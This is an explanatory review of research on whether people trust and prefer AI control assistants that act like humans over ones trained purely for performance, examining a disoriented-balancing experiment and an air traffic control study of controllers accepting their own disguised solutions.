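# Do people prefer an AI assistant that moves like a human, even when it helps less?

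## What the question means and the ideas it needs

People who steer, balance or fly something can get help from an AI assistant, a computer program that monitors the task and suggests or makes corrections. Engineers can train the program to get the best result it can or to act as a person would. These aims often lead to different advice, and researchers disagree about which kind of assistant people want, especially when the human-like one helps less.

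When a pilot flies through cloud at night, her eyes, inner ear and sense of her own body can give conflicting signals, leaving her unable to judge which way she is tilting. Aviation specialists call this spatial disorientation. *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration report that attributes 367 fatal general aviation accidents between 2003 and 2021 to spatial disorientation.

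An arrow on her display points left, which means she should push the stick left. One assistant would show that arrow because a long, hard push levels the aircraft fastest. Another would show it because a skilled pilot would give the stick a short tap, and would turn it off as soon as such a pilot let go. The fastest correction would serve her better if she could follow every instruction exactly, but she is disoriented, has a fraction of a second to respond, and may not believe an arrow that contradicts what she feels. Mannan, Hansen and colleagues (2024) tested a simplified version of this case with a balancing task in *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants*. Assistants trained for performance prevented more crashes than those trained on human recordings, but participants trusted them less.

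### Advice, shared control and teammates

The arrow only advises the pilot, who alone moves the stick and can easily ignore the advice. On the ten-level scale of automation that Mannan takes from the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, a computer that suggests a single option is at level 4. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Mannan cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about automation without human override. MCAS, an automatic system on that aircraft, relied on a faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots pulled up, and two aircraft crashed.

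*Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) defines shared control as a human and an automated system carrying out one task through a single input, such as a steering wheel. Both act at the same time, and the driver feels the machine's corrections in her hands. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) points out that a scale of automation levels does not fit this arrangement, because it doesn't allow for both acting at once. Designers instead adjust how forcefully the wheel connects the machine's inputs with the driver's. The driver then feels a disagreement, meaning a moment when person and assistant act or would act in different directions, as a physical tug.

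A teammate acts on its own. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a game in which a person and an AI agent each go after targets and each have a score. The player has no suggestion to reject and no steering wheel to hold against the agent, so she has to work around whatever it does. An odd teammate is harder to ignore than an odd arrow, so evidence from one of these arrangements applies to another only with some care.

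### Policies, rewards and the meaning of "optimal"

A *policy* is the rule an assistant uses to turn what it observes into an action or a suggestion. In a balancing task, the policy might take the current angle and speed of tilt and output a joystick movement. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at each moment, and a designer usually writes its formula.

In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over time, without being shown the right action. *Imitation learning* uses recordings of an expert to train a policy to do what the expert did in each situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two by whether the human expert judges the program's behaviour or provides a demonstration. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation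 Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, although some methods try to improve on poor demonstrations.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* also starts from recordings, but it infers the reward that the expert seems to be pursuing and then trains a policy on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish this from plain imitation, which is about how the expert acts rather than why. The resulting policy can match or outperform the expert. However, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that several different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. A pilot who makes only small stick movements may be trying to avoid overshooting or to keep her passengers comfortable. Her recordings may fit both explanations equally well, but the two could lead to different advice in an emergency that the recordings don't cover.

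A *performance-trained assistant* uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to score well on the task, while a *human-trained assistant* uses one that reproduces recorded human actions. In the joystick traces that Mannan and colleagues compare, proficient people balance with small, intermittent movements. A human-trained network predicted these movements with an error of 0.013. A performance-trained policy, which called for long, continuous pushes, had an error of 0.803, roughly sixty times as large, although that policy balances successfully when it works alone.

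It is tempting to describe the long pushes as the optimal solution and the small taps as a human approximation to it. But a policy is only ever optimal for a stated reward. Here is the one that Mannan and colleagues wrote for their balancing task, in which a crash happens at 60° from the balance point:

r = 0, if the angle θ lies within 30° of the balance point

r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.01d²), if it lies further out

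Here ω is the speed of rotation and d is the size of the joystick movement. Every state inside the 30° zone earns the same score, so a policy that held still at the balance point would score no better than one that swung between 25° left and 25° right. The researchers chose this formula to encourage the small adjustments that good human balancers make, but the standard algorithms learned to rotate straight to the balance point and stay there.

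The formula also has no term for whether a person could follow the advice. Mannan observes that a human may be unable to imitate how a reinforcement-learning agent solves a balancing task. If the designer subtracted points for instructions that people carry out late or badly, the optimal behavior would be different and perhaps more human-like. Some of the apparent conflict between performing well and acting like a person may therefore come from scoring the assistant as if it worked alone.

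### Working alone and working with a person

*Solo performance* is how well the assistant does the task alone, and *joint performance* is how well the person and the assistant do it together. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the distinction with tennis, where the best-ranked singles player is not necessarily the best doubles partner.

They back the comparison with a small model of advice. A user either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem herself costs an extra λ in effort. If she is right with probability a when she works alone, and if she takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, it pays her to accept only when that confidence is at least

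a − λ / (1 + β).

Suppose she is always right but slow, with a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5. The threshold is then 0.75. She disregards every recommendation with a lower confidence, so extra accuracy below the threshold doesn't help her, and a designer could trade it for more accuracy above the threshold. This shows that the most accurate adviser can be the wrong choice, but not that designers can easily build a better one. When Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on this principle, the expected benefit mostly rose, but the realised benefit fell on all four of their real-world datasets. They also modelled the users mathematically instead of testing the classifiers with people.

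*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong chess engines with Maia, a weaker program that imitates human players from roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In this team variant of chess, the engine names the type of piece to move and Maia picks the move. One of the paper's engines took about 60% of the points against teams led by Leela, a top engine, but less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess. It won as a partner because it planned its choices around the moves Maia was likely to make.

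Hamade and colleagues also tested whether resembling the weak partner was enough to help it. They put a second copy of Maia in the senior role, and it did not reproduce the success. Likeness alone was therefore not enough, and the weak partner benefited from skill that took its habits into account. Both members of every team were programs, so the study doesn't show whether this holds for human partners.

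With real players, an assistant can help the team but hurt the person in it, so "helps" needs a careful definition. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, people scored lowest with the agent that scored highest itself, which the researchers named Ignorant. Yet when targets were scarce, the combined score of person and agent was highest with Ignorant.

The AI's solo performance still matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, and they gained more where the AI alone was stronger than the human alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the pair did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone.

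*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) shows that the gap between two language models can be much smaller when they assist people than when they work alone. On questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, GPT-4o alone answered 71% correctly, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%, and people alone 55.5%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the two gains may not differ. The people in the study could converse with the model and catch its mistakes, which a pilot looking at an arrow has little time to do.

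### Trust, preference, acceptance and reliance

Suppose our pilot has landed and a researcher asks how much she trusted the assistant. Her answer on a questionnaire scale, such as one from "no trust at all" to "complete trust", is a *trust rating*. If she has flown with two assistants, the one she says she would rather have is her *preference*. She can prefer one assistant while trusting neither.

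Two other terms describe what she did in the air. *Acceptance* means following a particular suggestion, and researchers often report it as the share of suggestions that people follow. *Reliance* is broader and covers whatever she does with the assistant, including following its advice and leaving it switched on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is a subjective attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. They also point out that agreement with an AI does not show whether its advice changed anything. For example, a pilot who pushes left after seeing a left arrow may have been about to push left anyway.

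More acceptance is not always better. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of too much acceptance, such as people accepting suggestions more often than the system is right. The study measures *intended* reliance, or what people expect to do, which is an attitude and not an action.

For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about explanations from human experts and from AI. The students trusted teaching staff more but went to the AI more often, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One student who called the AI terrible at mathematics still used it when stuck at two in the morning. The interviews show that people can give an AI a low trust rating and still use it heavily, but eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the students' reliance was self-reported,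 not observed.

### Like whom, and in what respect

A *human-like strategy* is a way of doing the task in which the timing, size and direction of actions resemble those of people. According to Mannan and colleagues, the long pushes of the performance-trained policy in the balancing task look more like the movements of people who balance badly. An assistant could therefore be human-like by resembling a poor pilot, but in this debate "human-like" usually means like a competent person.

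Resembling competent people in general is also different from resembling a particular user. *Conformance* is the degree to which an assistant's solution matches the one its user would choose. One good pilot may correct early with light taps while another waits and corrects once, and a policy learned from a pool of recordings could suit neither. Mannan and colleagues adapted their assistants with data from groups of participants and left adaptation to a single person for future work, so their result is evidence about likeness to people in general, not about conformance.

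Moving like a human is different from having a human face or voice. A robot with arms and legs can move in ways no person would, and an arrow on a screen can move with a human rhythm. How human a movement is also differs from what people believe about its source. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports an experiment in which a human expert secretly controlled a supposed AI teammate, so its movements were human. Teams with this teammate still did worse than all-human teams, except on the easy tasks.

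Findings like the balancing result have three competing explanations. The first is that people accept help more readily when it agrees with what they would have done themselves, so an assistant should match its user. The second is that people want to stay in control and share in the work, so leaving decisions to them matters more than moving as they do. The third is that people want competence and will come to trust any assistant that reliably keeps them from crashing.

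## The balancing experiment that raised the question

Mannan and colleagues predicted that disoriented people trying to regain their balance would be more receptive to an assistant that balances the way people do, even if another strategy works better. They based this partly on research on machines that share control with a person. If such a machine sticks to the best strategy when its partner insists on a worse one, the partner may lose trust in it and stop using it.

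An assistant that balances well could avoid this problem by taking over the controls. In *Embodying Human-Like Modes of Balance Control Through Human-In-the-Loop Dyadic Learning*, Mannan, Vimal and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted a human to stay in control because some situations, such as dealing with other aircraft, can still call for human judgement. They argue that a pilot who stays in control also needs assurance that the advice draws on her own way of balancing.

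### The task

The task comes from research on human balance. In its original form, blindfolded people are strapped into a machine that rolls them from side to side, and they try to hold it steady with a joystick. The machine behaves like an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced above its pivot, like a broom standing on someone's palm. Gravity normally helps people feel how far they have tilted. Researchers removed that cue by laying the machine on its back, so people rolled without tilting relative to gravity. Ninety per cent of them reported disorientation, all of them drifted, and they improved very little with practice.

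The pendulum obeys the equation

angular acceleration = k sin θ, where k = 600°/s²

and θ is the angle from the balance point. The acceleration is zero at the balance point, about 104°/s² at 10° and 300°/s² at 30°, so a small error soon becomes a large one. If the pendulum starts at rest 15° from balance and nobody touches the joystick, it reaches the 60° crash limit after about 0.65 seconds.

Mannan and colleagues ran their experiment on a computer screen, with the same equation. A circular pattern of dots turns as the pendulum tilts. If all the dots turned together, a participant could see how far the pattern had rotated. In the disorienting version, only half of the dots move with the pendulum from one frame to the next, while the other half jump at random. Mannan and Krishnaswamy (2025) explain in *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* that people can then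 tell how fast they are moving but have difficulty telling how far they have fallen. For example, a participant might almost stop the pattern and relax without noticing that it is 20° from balance and about to fall again.

The researchers counted crashes and also looked at the joystick movements that lead to crashes or prevent them. A *destabilising* movement pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already falling. An *anticipatory* movement slows the pendulum as it returns to the balance point, so that it doesn't swing past.

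The assistant gave advice as an arrow pointing left or right. A separate network estimated how likely a crash was, and the arrow appeared when this estimate passed 80% and the pendulum was more than 12° from balance. It also appeared whenever the pendulum was more than 15° from balance, whatever the estimate. The researchers chose a high threshold because the crash predictor raised many false alarms, which might have made users trust the assistant less. Even so, according to Mannan, an arrow was on the screen 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the stage of the experiment.

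The arrow showed which way to push but not how hard. The assistants differed in the size of their movements, but a participant balancing with advice couldn't tell whether an assistant's strategy called for a full push or a light tap. She could detect a human-like strategy only from where the arrow pointed, when it appeared, how long it stayed and when it changed direction.

### How the assistants learned to balance

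The researchers trained 26 assistants and chose five of them for the experiment with people. Three of the five used reinforcement learning.

Two of these, SAC (soft actor-critic) and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), are named after standard algorithms for learning continuous movements. Both algorithms train one network to choose the joystick movement and another to estimate how much reward will follow. DDPG learns a single movement for each situation, while SAC learns a range of possible movements and explores more because it is rewarded for keeping that range wide. Both were trained on a simulated pendulum for 10,000 steps, with only the current tilt and speed as input.

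SAC and DDPG learned from the reward formula that has no penalty within 30° of balance. Beyond that, it penalises large pushes only slightly. If the formula measures tilt in radians, as the models' inputs do, the penalty for a 31° tilt is about 0.29 points per step, and a full push of the joystick adds only 0.01. This may be one reason why SAC and DDPG did not learn to push the joystick as lightly as a good human balancer does.

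The third assistant, SAC-AIRL, learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning instead of using this formula. This method trains two networks against each other. One produces balancing behaviour, and the other learns to distinguish it from recordings of four good human balancers. The first network receives a reward when the second classifies its behaviour as human. Like SAC and DDPG, SAC-AIRL still had to practise on the simulated pendulum, but it did so for 300,000 steps, thirty times as many.

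Mannan and colleagues group SAC-AIRL with the reinforcement-learning assistants, and it does learn by pursuing a reward. But that reward comes from human behaviour, so SAC-AIRL falls between a performance-trained assistant and a human-trained one. It was also the most effective helper, which makes it hard to use as evidence for a contrast between performing well and learning from people.

The other two assistants learned to predict the next joystick movement from recordings of 34 people on the rolling machine, each of whom had completed forty 100-second trials. One was an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a simple network that used only data from the current moment. The other was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network with a form of memory, which used data from the previous 0.2 seconds. The LSTM learned only from proficient balancers, while the MLP learned from good, medium and bad balancers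 together, so any human-like advice it gave did not necessarily resemble a competent person's.

The researchers also had each assistant balance the pendulum alone for three 30-second trials. The LSTM crashed eight times, and the other four assistants never crashed. Mannan and colleagues describe all of their human-trained networks as swinging back and forth in a human-like way. The LSTM did, at an average speed of 78° per second. But the other human-trained assistant, the MLP, hardly swung at all, according to the figures in Mannan's dissertation. It moved at an average of about 4° per second and stayed about 4° from balance, so it was about as steady as DDPG, a performance-trained assistant that averaged 3° per second and 5° from balance.

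### Tests with simulated pilots

Before testing with people, the researchers tried all 26 assistants on six simulated pilots, which were networks trained on human recordings to balance well, moderately or badly. Three learned from recordings made in the rolling machine and three from recordings of the screen task. Whenever an assistant gave advice, the simulated pilot had an 80% chance of following it, after a delay of about 0.4 seconds and with a small random error.

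Without help, the six pilots crashed 123 times in total. The changes that Mannan and colleagues report for each pilot add up to 86 fewer crashes with SAC-AIRL, 75 fewer with SAC, 68 fewer with DDPG, 32 fewer with the MLP and two more with the LSTM.

Assistance mostly helped the pilots who needed it. The bad pilot trained on the rolling machine crashed 27 times alone and twice with SAC, whereas the good pilot from the same recordings crashed seven times with or without SAC. The LSTM assistant was a second copy of this good pilot, with the same design and training recordings, and with its advice the pilot crashed ten times instead of seven. Hamade and colleagues found something similar in chess, where a second copy of Maia was a poor senior partner for the first. A pilot may gain little from an adviser with the same habits, especially if the advice arrives late.

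Preventing crashes didn't always make the balancing calmer. DDPG prevented 11 of the 17 crashes of the good pilot trained on the screen task, but it nearly doubled that pilot's average speed, from 53° to about 100° per second. SAC-AIRL prevented 15 of them and reduced the speed to about 30° per second. A real user might well dislike DDPG's help because it makes the motion more violent, regardless of whether DDPG moves like a person.

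The two families of assistants differed in both design and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. The researchers also trained the SAC and DDPG networks by behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning, on recordings of four good balancers. These versions weren't used in the human experiment, but they allow a better comparison because the network design stays the same. In Mannan's full results, the cloned SAC prevented 45 crashes, against 75 for the version trained on reward, and the cloned DDPG prevented 50, against 68. For networks of the same design, then, copying people made the advice less effective.

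The loss was much smaller, though, than the gap between the families of assistants that participants eventually used. Both cloned assistants prevented more crashes than the MLP or the LSTM. So did a different LSTM, which used 0.3 seconds of history to predict the movement 0.1 seconds ahead and prevented 35 crashes. The researchers selected assistants that significantly improved at least one of several measures, not necessarily crashes. If they had selected the human-trained assistants that prevented the most crashes, participants would have had less reason to see human-like advice as weaker.

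### Twenty participants and two sessions

Twenty healthy adults then took part in two sessions about a week apart. Every task consisted of three 30-second trials. In the first session, each participant balanced the pendulum alone and then with arrows from one of the five assistants. In the third task, the assistant controlled the pendulum while the participant watched and used the joystick to show which way it should go. Four people worked with each assistant, and the researchers did not tell them which type it was.

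During the third task, the computer stored every moment when the participant and the assistant pushed in opposite directions. Between the sessions, the researchers fine-tuned each assistant on its own disagreements with participants.

Participants disagreed with DDPG 132 times on average, with SAC 69 times and with SAC-AIRL 59 times. They disagreed with the MLP and the LSTM only about 28 times each. Mannan and colleagues take this as a sign that the reinforcement-learning assistants contradict human intuition. The difference fits their view, but the counts varied widely. The standard deviation for DDPG was 164, larger than the average, so a few trials with very many disagreements probably account for much of the total.

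A disagreement also doesn't show that the assistant was wrong. Mannan and Krishnaswamy, who present the same method as a live demonstration, deliberately collect corrections with the half-random display so that the assistant learns from a disoriented person. That person may push the wrong way, and the mistake then becomes training data. Fine-tuning could therefore make an assistant agree with people more often but balance less well.

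An earlier trial of the method with nine people had mixed results. Mannan and colleagues fine-tuned three networks, all trained on human recordings. The one that imitated good balancers barely improved and got worse on some measures, the one that imitated bad balancers changed little, and the one trained on people of all skill levels became noticeably steadier. Participants crashed less with advice from the good-balancer network than without it. Its advice helped a little more after fine-tuning, but this added gain was smaller than the gain from having the advice at all. Because none of the networks was performance-trained, Mannan and colleagues could not compare the two families.

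For the 2024 experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each assistant with six different settings and kept the best version. Mannan explains that for the MLP and the LSTM, "best" meant the smallest error in predicting a human trial that the network had not seen, while for the reinforcement-learning assistants it meant the highest average reward over five practice runs. Selecting for reward favours solo performance over likeness to people, so it may have undone some of the human influence that fine-tuning was supposed to add to SAC and DDPG.

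In the second session, participants again began by balancing alone. They then received advice from a different type of assistant than the one they had used a week earlier, first from the original version and then from the fine-tuned one. Nobody told them that the fine-tuned version had learned from people in the first session. At the end they filled in a questionnaire about both versions.

### What participants reported and what they did

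The questionnaire asked people to rate their trust in the assistant on a seven-point scale. With the original versions, four of the eight people who had a human-trained assistant reported high or very high trust, compared with only one of the twelve who had a reinforcement-learning assistant. The table shows the ratings as numbers from 1 to 7, alongside the other results for each assistant.

| Assistant | Learned from | Change in simulated pilots' crashes (123 unaided) | Average disagreements | Average trust, original version | Average trust, fine-tuned version | Advice followed |
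|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | reward formula | −75 | 69 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 43% |
| DDPG | reward formula | −68 | 132 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 53% |
| SAC-AIRL | reward inferred from good balancers | −86 | 59 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 51% |
| MLP | recordings of all skill levels | −32 | 28 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 32% |
| LSTM | recordings of good balancers | +2 | 28 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 42% |

Trust did not simply reflect how useful people found the advice. Three of the four people with the original DDPG assistant thought it had improved their balancing, yet none of them reported high trust in it. Only one of the four people with the original LSTM thought it had helped, but two reported high trust. These groups are very small, but the results suggest that DDPG got low ratings for some reason other than people thinking it was useless.

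Fine-tuning raised the average rating across all assistants only slightly, from 3.75 to 4.05. But when asked which of the two versions they would rather have, 14 of the 20 participants (70%) chose the fine-tuned one, three (15%) chose the original, and three had no preference.

Participants didn't press a button to accept advice, so the researchers inferred acceptance from their joystick movements. They assumed that a participant had followed a suggestion if she moved the joystick in the advised direction within 450 milliseconds. By this measure, participants followed about 44% of the advice. They followed DDPG's advice most often, at 53%, and the MLP's least often, at 32%, although the MLP had the highest average trust rating before fine-tuning.

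They also followed the fine-tuned versions less than the originals in the same session, by about four percentage points. The drop was much larger for the human-trained assistants. According to Mannan's figures, the rate fell from 44% to 30% for the LSTM and from about 35% to 23% for the MLP, while it rose from 44% to 56% for SAC-AIRL. People appeared to follow the LSTM less as their trust in it rose.

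This measure is too loose to show whether people rely on assistants they don't much trust. People who are struggling to balance move the joystick constantly, so many of their movements will match a recent arrow by chance or because they were about to push that way anyway. An arrow that points the same way for a long time also gives them more opportunities to match it than one that keeps changing. If DDPG's long pushes produced long-lasting arrows, its advice would have scored well even with people who ignored the screen. The researchers could have checked this by counting how often participants made the same movements when no arrow was showing, but they don't report doing so.

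It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The 2024 paper presents 44% as the share of suggestions that people followed. In the dissertation, Mannan gives figures that average to the same number, but describes them as shares of the whole trial and lists them next to the share during which an arrow was showing. If that description is right, people saw advice for 72% of the trial and followed it for 44%, so they followed about 61% of the advice they saw. The same calculation gives roughly 80% for DDPG and 46% for the MLP. DDPG still comes first and the MLP last, but participants would have followed advice much more often than the paper suggests.

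### How well the results support the conclusion

Mannan and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive to an assistant with a human-like strategy, even if that strategy is objectively worse. Their most direct evidence is the difference in trust before fine-tuning. It is fairly large, about one point on the seven-point scale, but is based on only 20 answers. They do not test it statistically, although they warn that each assistant had only four users.

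A Fisher exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as one in twelve against four in eight if the type of assistant made no difference to trust. That probability is about 0.11, or roughly one experiment in nine. A rank test, which uses all seven levels of the scale instead of only "high" or "not high", gives about 0.08. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. The data lean in the predicted direction but don't establish a difference, though a larger experiment might well confirm one.

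The result also depends on whether SAC-AIRL counts as human-trained. Its reward came from human recordings, and if that qualifies it, the split becomes one in eight against four in twelve. The Fisher test then gives a p-value of about 0.60, which leaves almost no evidence that people trust assistants more if those assistants learned from people.

The claim that the less trusted assistants helped more is also questionable. In the first session, the reinforcement-learning assistants reduced crashes more than the human-trained ones did, but Mannan and colleagues show this only in a bar chart and report no statistical test of the difference between the two families. After fine-tuning, the advantage often disappeared or reversed, and the human-trained assistants were often better at reducing speed and swinging. It is therefore hard to argue that participants who preferred a fine-tuned MLP or LSTM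 gave up performance for familiar movement.

Also, the published trust ratings come from the second session, when everyone used a different type of assistant than in the first. The four people who rated DDPG were therefore not the four whose crashes it had reduced a week earlier. The usual summary of the experiment, that people trusted the more effective assistants less, combines the performance of one set of users with the opinions of another. Participants answered questions about trust and the assistant's predictability in both sessions, but Mannan reports only the answers from the second. The first-session answers would be useful because many participants must have used one assistant from each family, so their two ratings could be compared.

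It isn't even clear that the original assistants helped people in the second session. To compare performance across tasks, the researchers gave each participant a combined score:

s = (60 − m)/60 + (1 − C/90) + (1 − D/100) + A/100 + (R/Rmax − C/Cmax)

Here m is the average distance from balance in degrees, and C is the number of crashes. D is the percentage of joystick movements that were destabilising, and A is the percentage that were anticipatory. R is the number of recoveries, in which a participant strayed beyond 20° and came back. Rmax and Cmax are the largest values of R and C in the data.

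To check whether people were getting better with practice, the researchers compared the scores for balancing alone in the two sessions and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). They also found no significant difference in the second session between balancing alone and balancing with the original assistant (p = 0.37). They infer that practice had little effect and that any later differences are likely to come from the assistance.

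But in the second comparison, participants had help in one task and not in the other, so if the result shows that practice made no detectable difference, it also shows that practice and AI advice together made none. The advice may still have been useful. The test combined five assistants, some of which may have helped while others made balancing harder, and 20 people are too few to reveal a modest benefit. The score may also hide some of the benefit because it gives points for recoveries, and a participant whose assistant keeps her within 20° of balance earns none. Still, the test provides no evidence that the original assistants improved people's balancing in the session in which people rated them.

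The statistical evidence for a preference for the fine-tuned versions is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in trust. If people had no real preference, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to three would occur only about once in 80 experiments. But the fine-tuned version always came last, after participants had practised with very similar advice for three trials. By then they may have become more comfortable with the arrows or learned when to ignore them. The finding that people hardly improve at disoriented balancing does not rule this out, because getting used to an assistant is a different skill from balancing. Varying the order would have dealt with the problem, as would a control group that used the original version twice without knowing it.

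Each participant compared a single assistant before and after fine-tuning, and nobody in the survey chose between DDPG and the LSTM. So even if order had no effect, the 70% would not show that people prefer human-trained assistants to performance-trained ones. The preference is evidence that further training on human corrections can make an assistant more attractive. It is less clear that people liked the fine-tuned assistants more because they were more human-like, since DDPG's advice also increased people's speed more after fine-tuning than before.

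SAC-AIRL complicates the explanation further. It learned from good human balancers, but none of its four users reported high trust in the original version. This may be because it did not move much like those balancers. When it balanced alone, it stayed almost still, moving at an average of 1° per second. People also disagreed with it about twice as often as with the MLP or the LSTM. An assistant can evidently learn what people are trying to achieve without learning to move like them. The cloned version of SAC would be a better comparison because it has the same network design as the original SAC and learned directly from people's movements. If the same participants used both, in random order, their ratings would be much easier to interpret.

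## The view that an assistant should act as its user would

Ten years before the balancing experiment, researchers in air traffic control ran an experiment in which the same people received both familiar and unfamiliar advice. They wanted to know why controllers, who keep aircraft a safe distance apart, often resist software designed to help them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes several cases of this resistance. Controllers found one tool for detecting conflicts too slow, and instead used it to replace the strips they use to track flights. In simulations of other tools, they sometimes felt that the automation was fighting them over how to solve a problem.

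Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn attribute part of this resistance to a mismatch between how people and machines solve problems. In air traffic control, two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to pass too close to each other. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are approaching the same point at right angles. The controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one in front, or turn both a little. An algorithm might choose the shortest detour, while a controller might turn one aircraft well behind the other because she can then stop watching them. Both solutions are safe, and which is better depends on how much fuel and how much of the controller's attention each one uses.

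The researchers call this kind of conformance *strategic conformance* and define it by the assistant's apparent way of solving problems. They say "apparent" because the user sees only the solution and has to guess at the reasoning behind it. If the assistant suggests the turn she would have chosen, she will probably assume it weighed the same considerations, even if it reached the answer in a completely different way.

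### The case for matching

The controller is responsible for the aircraft, so she has to judge advice before she accepts it, and she may have only seconds. She can judge a familiar solution quickly because she knows why someone would choose it and what usually happens next. With an unfamiliar one, she has to work out what it is for, check that it won't cause a new conflict and compare it with her own plan. If she runs out of time and rejects it, she gets no benefit from its extra efficiency.

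Matching could also help people accept a new assistant. People learn to trust a system by using it, but they may refuse to use one they don't yet trust. They might be more willing to use an assistant that begins with solutions they recognise. Westin therefore expects matching to help most when an organisation introduces a new system, and mainly with experts, who have settled ways of working.

Earlier designers had tried to imitate air traffic controllers as a group. CORA, a project of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, offered a list of solutions drawn from strategies that controllers commonly use. Westin, Borst and Hilburn concluded that the assistant should match the individual controller, because controllers differ in their strategies.

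There are serious objections to this. Westin lists some that Kirwan and Flynn had raised earlier against imitating controllers at all. An assistant that copies a controller's strategies offers no better solutions than she already has, and it will repeat her mistakes. Matching an individual adds another problem, because controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, and a colleague who takes over needs to understand what has been done and why. Training deliberately makes controllers' methods more alike, and a personal assistant could undo some of that.

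Westin accepts that matching may not improve any particular solution. He expects the benefit to come from people using the assistant at all, and from the effort they save when it proposes something they can approve quickly. The case for matching therefore depends on whether controllers accept familiar advice more often, and whether they gain more from doing so than they lose by missing better solutions.

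### Sixteen controllers and their own disguised solutions

*Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) reports an experiment from a European project called MUFASA. The researchers could not build an assistant that reasoned like a particular air traffic controller, so they faked one. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts without advice in two-minute simulations, with traffic moving at four times normal speed. They worked through four basic scenarios, each in four versions designed so that nobody would notice the repetition. A coloured band around the selected aircraft showed which headings were safe.

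The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into suggestions. When the controllers came back, they received these suggestions from what they believed was an automated system. Each one proposed a new heading, a new speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it safely but differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. In interviews afterwards, controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

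They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also rated their agreement with the advice about half a standard deviation higher when the solution was their own, and responded in 4.9 seconds on average instead of 5.9. All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.005, 0.001 and 0.007). They responded faster to their own solutions both when they accepted them (4.4 seconds against 5.0) and when they rejected them (6.0 against 7.2).

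The times fit the argument that people can judge familiar advice faster, but they don't show that people judge it equally well. Every suggestion was safe, and the researchers had told the controllers that the suggestions would always solve the conflict. A controller who accepted familiar advice without checking it would have produced the same data as one who checked it quickly and carefully. Including some faulty advice that looked familiar would have revealed the difference.

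Workload affected acceptance almost as much as likeness did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers under pressure may not have fully evaluated the advice. If familiar advice helps because it saves time, it should help most in busy scenarios, but the evidence is mixed. Familiar advice reduced response time more in busy scenarios (by 1.3 seconds, against 0.7 in quiet ones) but increased agreement less, and neither difference between busy and quiet scenarios was statistically significant.

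The design avoids several problems of the balancing experiment, in which different people rated assistants that differed in many ways. Each controller in MUFASA received both kinds of advice on the same display, supposedly from the same machine. Both kinds came from human controllers, so the difference can't be due to only one being human-like. If people only wanted advice that resembled what competent people do, a colleague's solution should have served as well as their own.

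This makes MUFASA stronger evidence for matching, but only for matching an individual. Mannan and colleagues' human-trained assistants learned from groups, so their advice was more like a colleague's solution, and MUFASA gives little reason to expect that participants would trust that advice more.

The comparison may still mistake a preference for better solutions for a preference for one's own. If twelve of the sixteen controllers solved a conflict by turning aircraft A and four by turning aircraft B, turning A would be the "own" solution for most of them and turning B the different one. If turning A were also better, controllers would accept their "own" solutions more often even if they didn't care about likeness. This could have happened in MUFASA, because Westin acknowledges that the geometry of each conflict favoured some solutions, for instance by making the detour shorter. In one scenario,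 more than half of all recorded solutions turned the same aircraft to the right, with or without an increase in speed. The researchers could check for this by comparing how often the same solution was accepted by controllers who had chosen it themselves and by those who had not.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The result that most surprised the researchers was that people rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own work. TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* reports 61 rejections in 256 replays, or 23.8%. One chapter of Westin's dissertation gives 64, or 25%, which fits the total of 337 acceptances that he reports for both kinds of advice.

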